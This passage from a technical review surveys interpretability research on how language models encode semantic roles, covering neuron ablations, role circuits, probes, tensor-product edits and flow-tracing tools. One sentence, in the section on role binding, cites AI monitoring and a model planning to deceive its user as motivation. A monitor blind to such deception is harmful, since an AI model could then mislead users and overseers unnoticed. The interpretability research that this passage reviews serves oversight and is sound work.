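The paper concludes that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, but the evidence for interference is weak. The 14.4-point gain from removing them comes from a single run of a model whose agent score was only 9.6 before the removal. That model's score for all roles on the same questions was 5.4, far below the 65.8 in the main experiment. In the repeated runs, the effect of removal shrinks towards zero as the models grow, but it never becomes a clear improvement (the +0.5 has a standard deviation of 1.5). Removing random neurons changed almost nothing, so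 the losses in the small models seem specific to the chosen neurons.

Neurons for time expressions did not show this fading. Removing them lowered the time score by 2.4 to 4.9 points in all four of the team's own models. In GPT-2, the score fell more in the medium model (3.9 points) than in the small one (0.5).

### A circuit for each role?

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for whole circuits instead of neurons. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that introduce the role. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the model should predict a goal, such as "office". After "The courier delivered the package with the", it should predict an instrument, such as "truck". They kept only the pairs in which the model completed both prompts correctly.

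The study covers eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. It excludes agents and themes because they are the same in both prompts of a pair. For each role, Aljaafari and colleagues scored the model's connections with EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, and kept the 200 strongest. They did this for Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and for Llama 3.2 1B.

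The paper's main result is that the top 20 nodes in Pythia-1B hold 89% to 92% of the attribution for the four roles it focuses on. These percentages cover only the 200 retained edges, not the whole model, so we can't tell from them how much attribution lies outside those edges. The 200 edges connect only 31 to 36 nodes, so the top 20 would hold 56% to 65% even if every node counted equally.

The circuits are also less compact than their node counts suggest. The final diagrams for Pythia-1B have 18 to 22 nodes per role, of which only 2 to 7 are attention heads. The rest are feed-forward blocks, plus the model's input and output. Every diagram must include at least 12 of the model's 16 feed-forward blocks, and each block contains 8,192 neurons.

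Aljaafari and colleagues describe the circuits as largely distinct because different roles shared few of their most important components. However, the attention heads in the diagrams overlap a good deal. Head 2 of layer 12 appears for all eight roles, and head 5 of layer 14 appears for every role except path. These two heads may do something that all the prompts require, such as helping select a noun that fits the preposition.

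A model could complete these prompts without representing roles, just by learning that places often follow "to the" and tools often follow "with the". The design makes this more likely because each role has its own list of suitable nouns.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested the objection by changing the preposition while keeping the role. For instruments, they replaced "with the" with "using the" or "by the", and for locations they switched between "in the", "at the" and "near the". They again kept only prompts where the model predicted the original noun. On a scale where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, the instrument circuit's score rose from 0.64 to 0.66 and the location circuit's fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The top 20 nodes' share of the attribution changed by less than 0.03.

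So the circuits don't depend on one exact phrase. But a model could also have learned that tools follow "using the", and the new prompts still call for the same kind of noun. The team planned to check whether the same nodes still ranked highest but didn't report that comparison, so a similar share for the top 20 could come from a different set of 20 nodes.

A harder test would keep the preposition and change the role. The paper notes that "with" introduces an instrument in "with the truck" but a companion in "with Mary". If the instrument circuit mattered for "with the truck" but not for "with Mary", it would be responding to more than the preposition.

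The Pythia developers saved copies of their models throughout training, so Aljaafari and colleagues could date when the model starts to depend on each role's circuit and when that circuit's main nodes stop changing. They write that the nodes settle first, but their table for Pythia-1B shows the opposite order for two of the four main roles and a tie for a third.

| Role | Model needs the circuit from step | Main nodes stable from step |
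|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 32 | 128 |
| Location | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | never met the criterion | 50,000 |

The other four roles also became indispensable before their nodes settled. The order in the text does hold in the 14-million-parameter model for three of the four roles with reported dates. But the dates are doubtful, because the goal circuit in Pythia-1B counts as indispensable from step 0, before the model has learned anything.

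The paper also concludes that the circuits develop gradually. Its evidence is that it is very uncertain when any sudden transition would have happened. For the time role, the 95% confidence interval runs from step 128 to step 114,000. An interval this wide is compatible with gradual change, but the data could also be too noisy to show when a sudden change happened.

To measure how much two models use the same parts, Aljaafari and colleagues took the top 30 nodes from each and divided the number of shared nodes by the number that appeared in either list. They did the same for edges.

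| Models | Shared nodes | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia-1B and Llama 1B | 51% | 14% |

They infer that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. However, a node's name gives only its type and place in the model. Head 2 of layer 12 in Pythia has no special relation to head 2 of layer 12 in Llama, because heads are numbered arbitrarily. Both 1-billion-parameter models have 16 layers. If their lists shared all 16 feed-forward blocks, the input and the output, but no attention heads, the overlap would still be 18/42, or 43%. The highest figure in the table may therefore be mostly due to both circuits including nearly every feed-forward block.

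### A grammatical circuit for comparison

A much smaller circuit handles subject–verb agreement in the same Pythia-1B model. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, narrowed it to 18 neurons and one attention head. They tested candidate components in two ways on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", where the verb that follows must agree with "key".

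Let $G$ be the model's preference for "is" over "are", measured as a difference in log probability. Necessity is the share of this preference that disappears when the researchers replace a component's activations with their average values. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards that for "The keys to the cabinet" when they copy in the component's activations from that prompt:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{average}}}{G_{\text{singular}}}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{plural}}}$$

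Suppose the preference is 3 for the singular prompt and −3 for the plural one. If averaging a component's activations lowers the singular prompt's preference from 3 to 0.6, the component's necessity is 2.4/3, or 80%. If swapping in its activations from the plural prompt lowers that preference from 3 to −1.5, its sufficiency is 4.5/6, or 75%.

Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's circuit for subject-verb agreement kept changing long after the model had learned the task. The model was 99% accurate by training step 2,000 of 143,000, when two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb. A third head later took over this role, and the circuit used fewer neurons. They also found that the final circuit worked for other sentence structures and for Wikipedia text.

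This shows that a language model can develop a very compact mechanism for a relation between words. Agreement is easier than semantic roles because the model only has to carry one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. To answer "Who saved whom?", it has to keep track of two people and each one's role.

### Binding a role to an entity

A model that represents "doctor", "nurse" and the roles "agent" and "patient" must also link each person to a role to represent who treated whom. This link is called role binding. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT.

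They were mainly interested in a small part of the residual stream that Gurnee and colleagues had described earlier in 2026 and called a workspace. It consists of directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word, so researchers can read it as a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also contains role bindings. This question matters for monitoring AI systems because a monitor that reads only a list of concepts could not tell whether the model was planning to deceive its user or the user was planning to deceive the model.

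The test sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in several constructions, including actives and passives. The table shows how often a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified a person's role. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Source of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
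| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part, same size as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the models represent roles almost entirely outside the workspace. More flexible probes did not change the result.

The near-perfect scores hold only for pairs of people the probe was trained on. When the team trained it on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28% for the full residual stream, well below chance. Accuracy at the word for the person was 59% to 64%. So the probes learned patterns that distinguish "doctor as agent" from "doctor as patient", but not a strong signal for agents in general. This may explain why Denning and colleagues found so little role information in models' vectors.

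**Steering.** The next experiment added a vector to the residual stream to make the model treat a person as more agent-like. The model then answered "Who treated someone?". In one example, the log-odds of answering "doctor" instead of "lawyer" averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient, a gap of 10.25. If the vector raises both figures by 1, the gap stays the same, and the model has only become more inclined to say "doctor". The gap changes only if the vector's effect depends on the doctor's role in the sentence.

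In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99. A random vector had almost no effect. The vectors affected the answer without affecting the binding between people and roles. The gap between roles hardly changed, and it changed about as much with a vector for someone who wasn't in the sentence. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, the changes were −0.18 for the right person and −0.22 for the absent one.

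This partly results from how the team chose the vectors. They used the gradient of the preference for one name over the other, which finds a direction that promotes a name and may have nothing to do with roles. They also checked the editing method separately by trying to turn one person into another. This failed on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak to change a binding.

The third experiment ablated (removed) the workspace's ten most active directions at one position. This might damage the model's information about who was in the sentence as well as their roles, so the team also asked the model about the people's professions. For each question, they measured the loss as the fractional fall in the model's margin for the right answer, then subtracted the loss on professions from the loss on roles. If the margin falls by 30% on roles and 2% on professions, the loss specific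 to binding is 0.28.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the person's position lowered accuracy on the role question from 99% to 74%. The loss specific to binding was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for random directions. Removing the original directions at the end of the sentence had no effect. Two other ways of finding the workspace gave similar results.

Dawlah and colleagues report no such damage in the other two models. This is clear for Qwen3.6-27B, where the loss was only 0.014. Gemma-3-12B is harder to judge. Its loss at the person's position was 0.273, almost the same as in the larger Gemma model, but random directions caused a loss of 0.101, and the two questions were not equally difficult for this model. The comparison is therefore unreliable and can't rule out an effect.

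In Gemma-3-27B-IT, a probe can barely read roles from the workspace, yet ablating the workspace makes the model much worse at answering role questions. These results are hard to reconcile, but the workspace may hold the person's identity in a form that a later layer needs to attach a role, even if the role itself is stored elsewhere.

### Editing a role

The studies so far mostly tried to find or remove role information, but in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to rewrite it. They started from the tensor product representation, Paul Smolensky's proposal for representing structure in vectors.

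If a model simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation avoids this by giving each position a vector of its own and multiplying it with the vector for the word that fills the position:

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of the matrices into a vector of the right size. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

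$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

McCoy and colleagues trained equations of this form to imitate the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they then replaced the model's own vectors for the input with the imitations. With the best choice of roles for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

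This lets researchers edit a role by subtracting one vector and adding another. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, including changes to words as well as roles, the model gave the expected output 90.3% of the time on average. This is direct evidence that the model uses the structure they found.

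When they edited only the vectors at the word itself, changing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and to spread information about its role over the positions that follow.

They also checked whether the model has a general way of combining words with roles or a separate code for every combination. They trained their equations without some of the combinations, then tested whether the equations could predict the model's vectors for those. If the codes were unrelated, the equations could do no better than guess which word goes where, and in a sentence with three unfamiliar combinations a guess is right one time in six. The equations did much better than guessing on every task except arithmetic.

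These roles are positions such as "subject noun", not semantic roles such as agent. The grammar tasks used active sentences, so the subject of a verb like "stopped" was also its agent, and the edits can't separate the two. With more varied sentences, including passives, a description based on word order fit the vector at the full stop better than one based on grammar. The method also depends on the researchers' choice of roles, and a successful imitation may contain distinctions that the model doesn't make.

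If models do bind semantic roles by multiplication, this could explain why Dawlah and colleagues' probes transferred so poorly. The difference between the doctor as agent and the doctor as patient would be

$$f_{\text{doctor}} \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})$$

For the driver, only the first factor would change. If the vectors for "doctor" and "driver" are unrelated, the two differences point in unrelated directions, and a linear probe trained on doctors would perform at chance on drivers. This explanation is incomplete, because the probes at the end of the sentence did much worse than chance.

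### Compact or distributed?

The studies seem to disagree about whether role information is concentrated or spread out, partly because they measure different things. Aljaafari and colleagues count heads and feed-forward blocks, Griffiths and Musolesi also count neurons, and McCoy and colleagues look at positions in the text. Role information can be concentrated by one of these measures and spread out by another. For example, a single attention head could write a role into the vectors of every later word.

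The same results can be described as either distributed or concentrated. Griffiths and Musolesi disabled attention layers and feed-forward blocks one at a time and counted how many it took to account for 80% of the total effect on the agent score. The count rose from 2.3 of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium, which they interpret as a shift towards distributed coding. However, the share of the model's components fell from 58% to 44%.

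For roles, the evidence for distributed coding is somewhat stronger. The supposedly compact circuits include most of the model's feed-forward blocks, removing agent neurons has little effect in the larger pretrained models, and editing a role at a single position works poorly. No role circuit found so far is nearly as small as the 18 neurons and one head that Yao and colleagues found for agreement. But these studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of a role, and only Dawlah and colleagues tested agents and patients in models with more than 10 billion parameters.

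Those models clearly work out roles, since they answered "Who treated someone?" correctly 79% to 99% of the time before any editing. It is still uncertain which of the decodable patterns they use to do it. Dawlah and colleagues suggest replacing the vector at one position with the vector from a sentence with the roles reversed. If the model then named the other person, that position would contain a binding that the model uses, and researchers could compare the effects of weaker edits with the size of that change.

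## How can flow through the layers be labelled with semantic roles?

Since attention heads and circuits don't supply reliable role labels, the labels have to come from outside the model. A role parser, a separate program trained on annotated text, can mark the agent, the theme and the other participants in a sentence. Researchers can then add up the flow between the marked phrases and see, for example, how much of the vector at a verb came from the instrument. But the labels describe the sentence, and the model may not represent those roles, so researchers also need to compare the results with those from shuffled labels and run a causal test.

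### From a flow matrix to a table of roles

A parser works on words and a language model works on tokens, so the researcher first copies each word's label to all of its tokens. If the model splits "courier" into "cour" and "ier", both tokens are labelled as part of the agent. Markers that the model adds, such as the one at the beginning of the text, go in a separate category, because an attention sink's large score could otherwise be assigned to one of the phrases.

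The next step is to compute a flow matrix $F$, in which $F_{i,j}$ is the share of position $i$'s vector that came from token $j$. Any method that produces such shares will do, though ALTI is a safer choice than plain rollout. The flow into phrase $a$ from phrase $b$ is then the average over all pairs of their tokens:

$$R_{a,b} = \frac{1}{|a|\,|b|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b} F_{i,j}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two phrases. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) uses the same kind of average to measure each layer's flow from ordinary tokens to tokens that serve as "process labels". Its baseline is the flow among the ordinary tokens.

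Suppose in an encoder, "delivered" supplies 0.40 of its own final vector, and the rest of the courier sentence supplies the shares in the table. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Phrase | Role | Share from each token | Sum | Sum divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the courier | agent | 0.03, 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.090 |
| the package | theme | 0.02, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| to the office | destination | 0.03, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
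| with the truck | instrument | 0.04, 0.01, 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.057 |

The instrument ranks second by sum but third after dividing by phrase length, because two words in its phrase contribute little. If we counted only the main nouns, "truck" and "package" would tie at 0.12. A ranking that changes with this choice doesn't mean much, so it makes sense to report all three versions.

Even a stable ranking could reflect the phrases' positions rather than their roles. To check this, the researcher collects many sentences and compares phrases of the same length that begin at the same distance from the verb. "With the truck" is three tokens long and begins six tokens after the verb, so it is grouped with all other such phrases, including times, places and reasons. The researcher shuffles the role labels within the group, recomputes the average for "instruments", and repeats this a thousand times. If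 the real average is 0.057 and 990 of the shuffled averages are below 0.053, the role predicts something that length and distance don't. If the shuffled averages centre on 0.057, the role adds nothing to the prediction.

Agents are harder to check in this way. The phrase just before an active English verb is usually its subject, so the comparison group has to be subjects that aren't agents, such as "the window" in "The window broke". Shuffling also doesn't control for the kind of noun, which matters for instruments because they are mostly tools and vehicles.

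The last step is to intervene on the strong links. In a model that can answer questions, the researcher could block the flow from "with the truck" to "delivered" and ask what the courier used. Suppose this lowers the logit gap between "truck" and a wrong answer from 4.0 to 1.0, but only to 3.7 when the question is which vehicle the sentence mentions. That would suggest the link carries information about what the truck was used for, not just that there was a truck. Blocking the direct link may not be enough, since information can also travel through "office" or another position in between.

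### What existing tools trace and label

No published system appears to join flow through several layers to PropBank-style roles. Several tools do part of the job.

*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) is a browser tool that displays attention beside linguistic annotation. It gives every head of a model such as BERT a syntactic score and a semantic score. The syntactic score is the head's accuracy on the grammatical relation it matches best, as in Clark and colleagues' test. The semantic score measures how closely the head's attention to each word follows that word's sentiment rating. If a dataset has no such ratings, the tool uses each word's importance to the prediction instead. A head can therefore get a high semantic score by attending to "awful" in a film review, even if its attention does not reflect who did what to whom.

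Users of Dodrio can compare the links an attention head predicts with a parser's grammatical links. In one example, a head in BERT connects "it" to "film", the noun it refers to. Links between predicates and their arguments could replace the grammatical ones without much change to the display. But Dodrio shows the attention weights of individual heads and doesn't follow information from layer to layer.

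*Prometheus Mind* (2026) takes a similar head-by-head approach, listing five heads each for verbs, objects, time expressions and subjects in the decoder Qwen3-4B. It classifies a head as a verb head if the head gives more attention to verbs than to other words on average. A head could meet this criterion by attending to every verb in the text, without linking any of them to the right noun.

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) computes maximum flow from the decoder's layers back to the source words to study how translation models handle negation, but it does not label the flow with semantic roles. It shows that researchers can use multi-layer flow to study a linguistic question, and the same design would work for roles such as agent or instrument.

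Singh and Mueller (2025), in *Semantic Pathway*, draw the path of each token's vector through the layers of GPT-2. They flatten the vectors into two dimensions and can label each point with the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. To choose which earlier tokens to show, the tool averages the attention weights over the heads and adds them up over the layers:

$$\text{Influence}(t_i) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{(l,h)}(t_g, t_i)$$

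where $t_g$ is the generated token and $t_i$ an earlier one. This counts only direct attention from $t_g$, so information that arrives through another position gets no credit. In the two-token network from the rollout example, the formula would give the tokens 0.7 and 1.3, while rollout slightly favoured the first token. Singh and Mueller list attention flow tracking as future work. The word labels also have limits, since in the middle layers the nearest words were often "of" or "in".

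*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) traces flow down through the layers, starting from the prediction at the top. At each layer, it divides the flow between the attention block and the residual connection in proportion to the lengths of their vectors. If the attention block adds a vector of length 1 to a residual vector of length 4, it gets 20% of the flow. The tool then divides this 20% among the positions by their average attention weight. A position with an average weight of 0.3 gets 6% of the flow, even if the heads copied a very short vector from it, so attention sinks can still look important.

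InTraVisTo labels each vector with the word it would predict if the model stopped there. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked to write 13843234 in reverse and swapped an 8 and a 3. At the position where the model went on to write "3", InTraVisTo showed an "8" in the output of a feed-forward block a few layers from the top. Brunello and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector for "8" into the model. The swapped digits then came out in the right order, but the model added an extra digit at the end.

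*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) uses the same kind of label on a finer graph, whose nodes are single neurons or small groups of internal vectors. After the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block of GPT-2 raises the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The outputs of the block's two strongest heads decode to "Yamato" and "cities". VISIT shows only the strongest connections to keep the graph readable, assuming that these matter most.

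Decoded words are a poor substitute for role labels. In a decoder, the vectors from late layers at "courier" mostly help to predict the next word, so they might be decoded as "delivered" or "arrived". Neither word would show whether the model represents the courier as an agent.

### Labelled spans in circuit discovery

The existing method closest to a role-by-role table comes from research on circuits. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) introduced PEAP, the version of edge attribution patching that covers links between positions. Older methods add up an edge's scores over all positions, so a score of 100 at one word and −100 at another would cancel to 0. The researchers ranked GPT-2 Small's edges with and without this cancellation on IOI, the task about Mary and John. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9%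 for rankings from different samples of prompts.

Keeping positions apart makes it hard to combine sentences of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues therefore define a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt in a dataset shares. In a task about how long events lasted, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the "Subject" span. The score of an edge $e$ between two spans is

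$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the links between individual tokens that $e$ stands for in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ estimates the effect of patching each one. Suppose "war" scores 0.6 in one prompt, and the two tokens of "Black Plague" score 0.3 and 0.1 in another. The average for the Subject span is then (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

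This is nearly the table $R$, except that the scores estimate causal effects instead of shares of a vector and are not divided by span length. PEAP also scores a head's queries, keys and values separately, so it can distinguish a span that a head copied from one that affected where the head attended.

Haklay and colleagues ran experiments on IOI and the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, and on IOI and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to test how often it predicted the same final token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than ordinary ones, fewer by several orders of magnitude on the greater-than task. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions must include each of its edges at every position.

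Writing schemas by hand is laborious, so the team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them and apply them to the prompts. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B made too many invalid assignments. Claude's schemas gave results that matched those of human schemas when Claude also received a list of the tokens to which the tested model was most sensitive. Without the list, Claude put all four digits of a year into one span. With it, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, which the greater-than task depends on, as the human schema did. A role parser has the same weakness as Claude without the list, because it divides a sentence by its meaning, not by how the model processes it.

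A schema of agent, verb, theme and instrument would fit this method well if all the sentences had the same structure. The method requires the same spans in the same order, so "The courier delivered the package" and "The package was delivered by the courier" can't share a schema, even though comparing such pairs is necessary to tell agents from subjects. A researcher could find one circuit for each structure and check whether the same heads link the agent to the verb in both.

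### Roles of words and roles of components

Papers on circuits often use "role", and sometimes even "semantic role", to mean the function of an attention head or feed-forward block. A name mover head, for example, copies names, whatever part the named person plays in the event. In a flow graph, functional tags therefore belong on the components and semantic roles on the phrases that the components connect.

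AI systems can now assign some functional tags automatically. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. It has 163 components, each tagged as a mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator. For example, one model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A feed-forward block is tagged as an indicator because it marks each "x", and an attention head is tagged as an aggregator because it combines these marks.

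The team's system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a function, and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. It gets up to three attempts per component. The table shows the results with four language models. The description score rates the system's written account of each component from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Correct tags | Description score | Whole task identified |
|---|---|---|---|
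| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tag scores seem less impressive when compared with simple guessing. The benchmark has 43 attention components, the same as the combined number of aggregators and routers. If those two tags belong to the attention components and the other three to the feed-forward blocks, guessing the most common tag for each type would be right 64% of the time, which is barely worse than Qwen's 67%. The description scores separate the models more clearly.

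Skipping the tests lowered tag accuracy by 4 to 7 points for the three stronger models. General-purpose coding agents may also skip the tests without being told to. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed steps, it intervened on the model in only 15 of them.

HyVE was also tested on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini's descriptions often presented a signal that only correlated with the answer as its cause. A system that assigns semantic roles could easily make the same mistake, for example by labelling a head that tracks subjects as an agent head because agents are usually subjects.

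### Errors, long phrases and several verbs

Parser errors carry over into the table of roles. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) reports an F1 score of 87.5 for its best parser on a standard collection of English texts. If each of the four phrases around "delivered" independently had an 87.5% chance of being right, all four would be right only 59% of the time.

Keeping only the labels that two parsers agree on still leaves many wrong labels. Youm and colleagues' parser and an older one, AllenNLP, gave the same label to 95% of tokens, but that shared label was wrong for about 11% of all tokens. Both parsers build on BERT and were trained on the same kind of data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

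Scores also drop on unfamiliar kinds of text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, fine-tuned a Llama model that scored 89.1 on newspaper text and 81.1 on text from other sources. A general model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned can score much lower. In Youm and colleagues' test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 44.3 at best, even with a grammatical analysis in the prompt. Hand-annotated sentences would be safer for a first study.

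Youm and colleagues found cases where a parser split one phrase, such as "a long section of road", into two phrases with the same role. Merging the pieces corrects this, and a misplaced boundary usually moves only a word or two. Attaching a phrase to the wrong word causes a larger error. If the parser treats "the office with the truck" as a single place, the destination in the invented example grows to six tokens, its score rises from 0.037 to 0.047, and the instrument disappears from the table. This parse is also grammatical, so the model may interpret the sentence the same way, in which case the "wrong" parse would describe the model correctly.

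Even if a phrase's boundaries are correct, the model may store information about its role outside them. For example, it could store information about the package's role at the next word, "to", which the parser assigns to the destination. The table would then count the flow of that information as flow to or from the wrong role. Repeating the analysis with each phrase extended by one or two tokens would show how sensitive the results are to this.

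Most real sentences also have more than one predicate. Youm and colleagues' test set has 32,617 predicates in 11,289 sentences, or about three per sentence, and a phrase can have a different role for each. In "The guard saw the courier who delivered the package", the courier is the agent of "delivered" and the thing seen for "saw". Parsers handle this by labelling one predicate at a time, and the flow analysis can do the same, with a separate table for each verb. But the flow between "courier" and "package" then appears in both tables, and $F$ does not show which event it concerns.

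For sentences made of two simple clauses joined by "and", McCoy and colleagues used six roles: the subject, verb and object of each clause. These roles keep the two events apart because each noun belongs to only one of them. They wouldn't work for a sentence containing "the courier that the guard saw", because the courier is the object of "saw" and also has a role in the main clause.

### Nouns that come before their verb

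All of this is harder in decoders, which include almost all the models that people use to generate text. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) notes that later words in these models can't pass information back to earlier ones. In the courier sentence, $F$ from "delivered" to "courier" is therefore always zero, even if the model connects the two words, because the connection can only run from "courier" to "delivered". The possible directions also change between active and passive sentences.

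| Sentence | Agent and verb | Theme and verb |
|---|---|---|
| The courier delivered the package. | the verb draws on the agent | the theme draws on the verb |
| The package was delivered by the courier. | the agent draws on the verb | the verb draws on the theme |

An average over "flow from verb to agent" would mix real values from passives with zeros from sentences where the architecture makes that flow impossible. The researcher should count only the direction in which flow is possible in each sentence. Shuffled labels must also stay on the same side of the verb, or the comparison will mostly detect word order.

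"The courier delivered the package" and "The courier was delivered to the wrong address" both begin with "The courier", so a decoder computes the same vectors for those two words in both sentences. The vector at "courier" can encode a prediction of the noun's role, but not the role itself. The model can determine the role only at the verb or later, so those are the positions to examine.

Griffiths and Musolesi avoided this problem by putting a question such as "Who took a walk?" before the sentence, so that the model can use the question, including its verb, as it processes each word. But the question also specifies which role to find, so the flow may differ from when the model processes the sentence alone. Writing the sentence twice would let every noun in the second copy use information from the whole first copy, but heads that attend to earlier copies of the same word would add strong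 flow unrelated to roles.

The same restriction casts doubt on one of Singh and Mueller's observations. They report that the vectors of earlier words shift as GPT-2 adds more text, and their tool shows the same "of" following different paths for two outputs. If the text up to and including "of" is the same in both, its vectors can't differ. The paths may differ because the tool flattens the vectors into two dimensions, which can put identical vectors in different places if this is done separately for each output. Someone who saw the path of "courier" move after the verb appeared might conclude that the word had just acquired its role, even though nothing at that position had changed.
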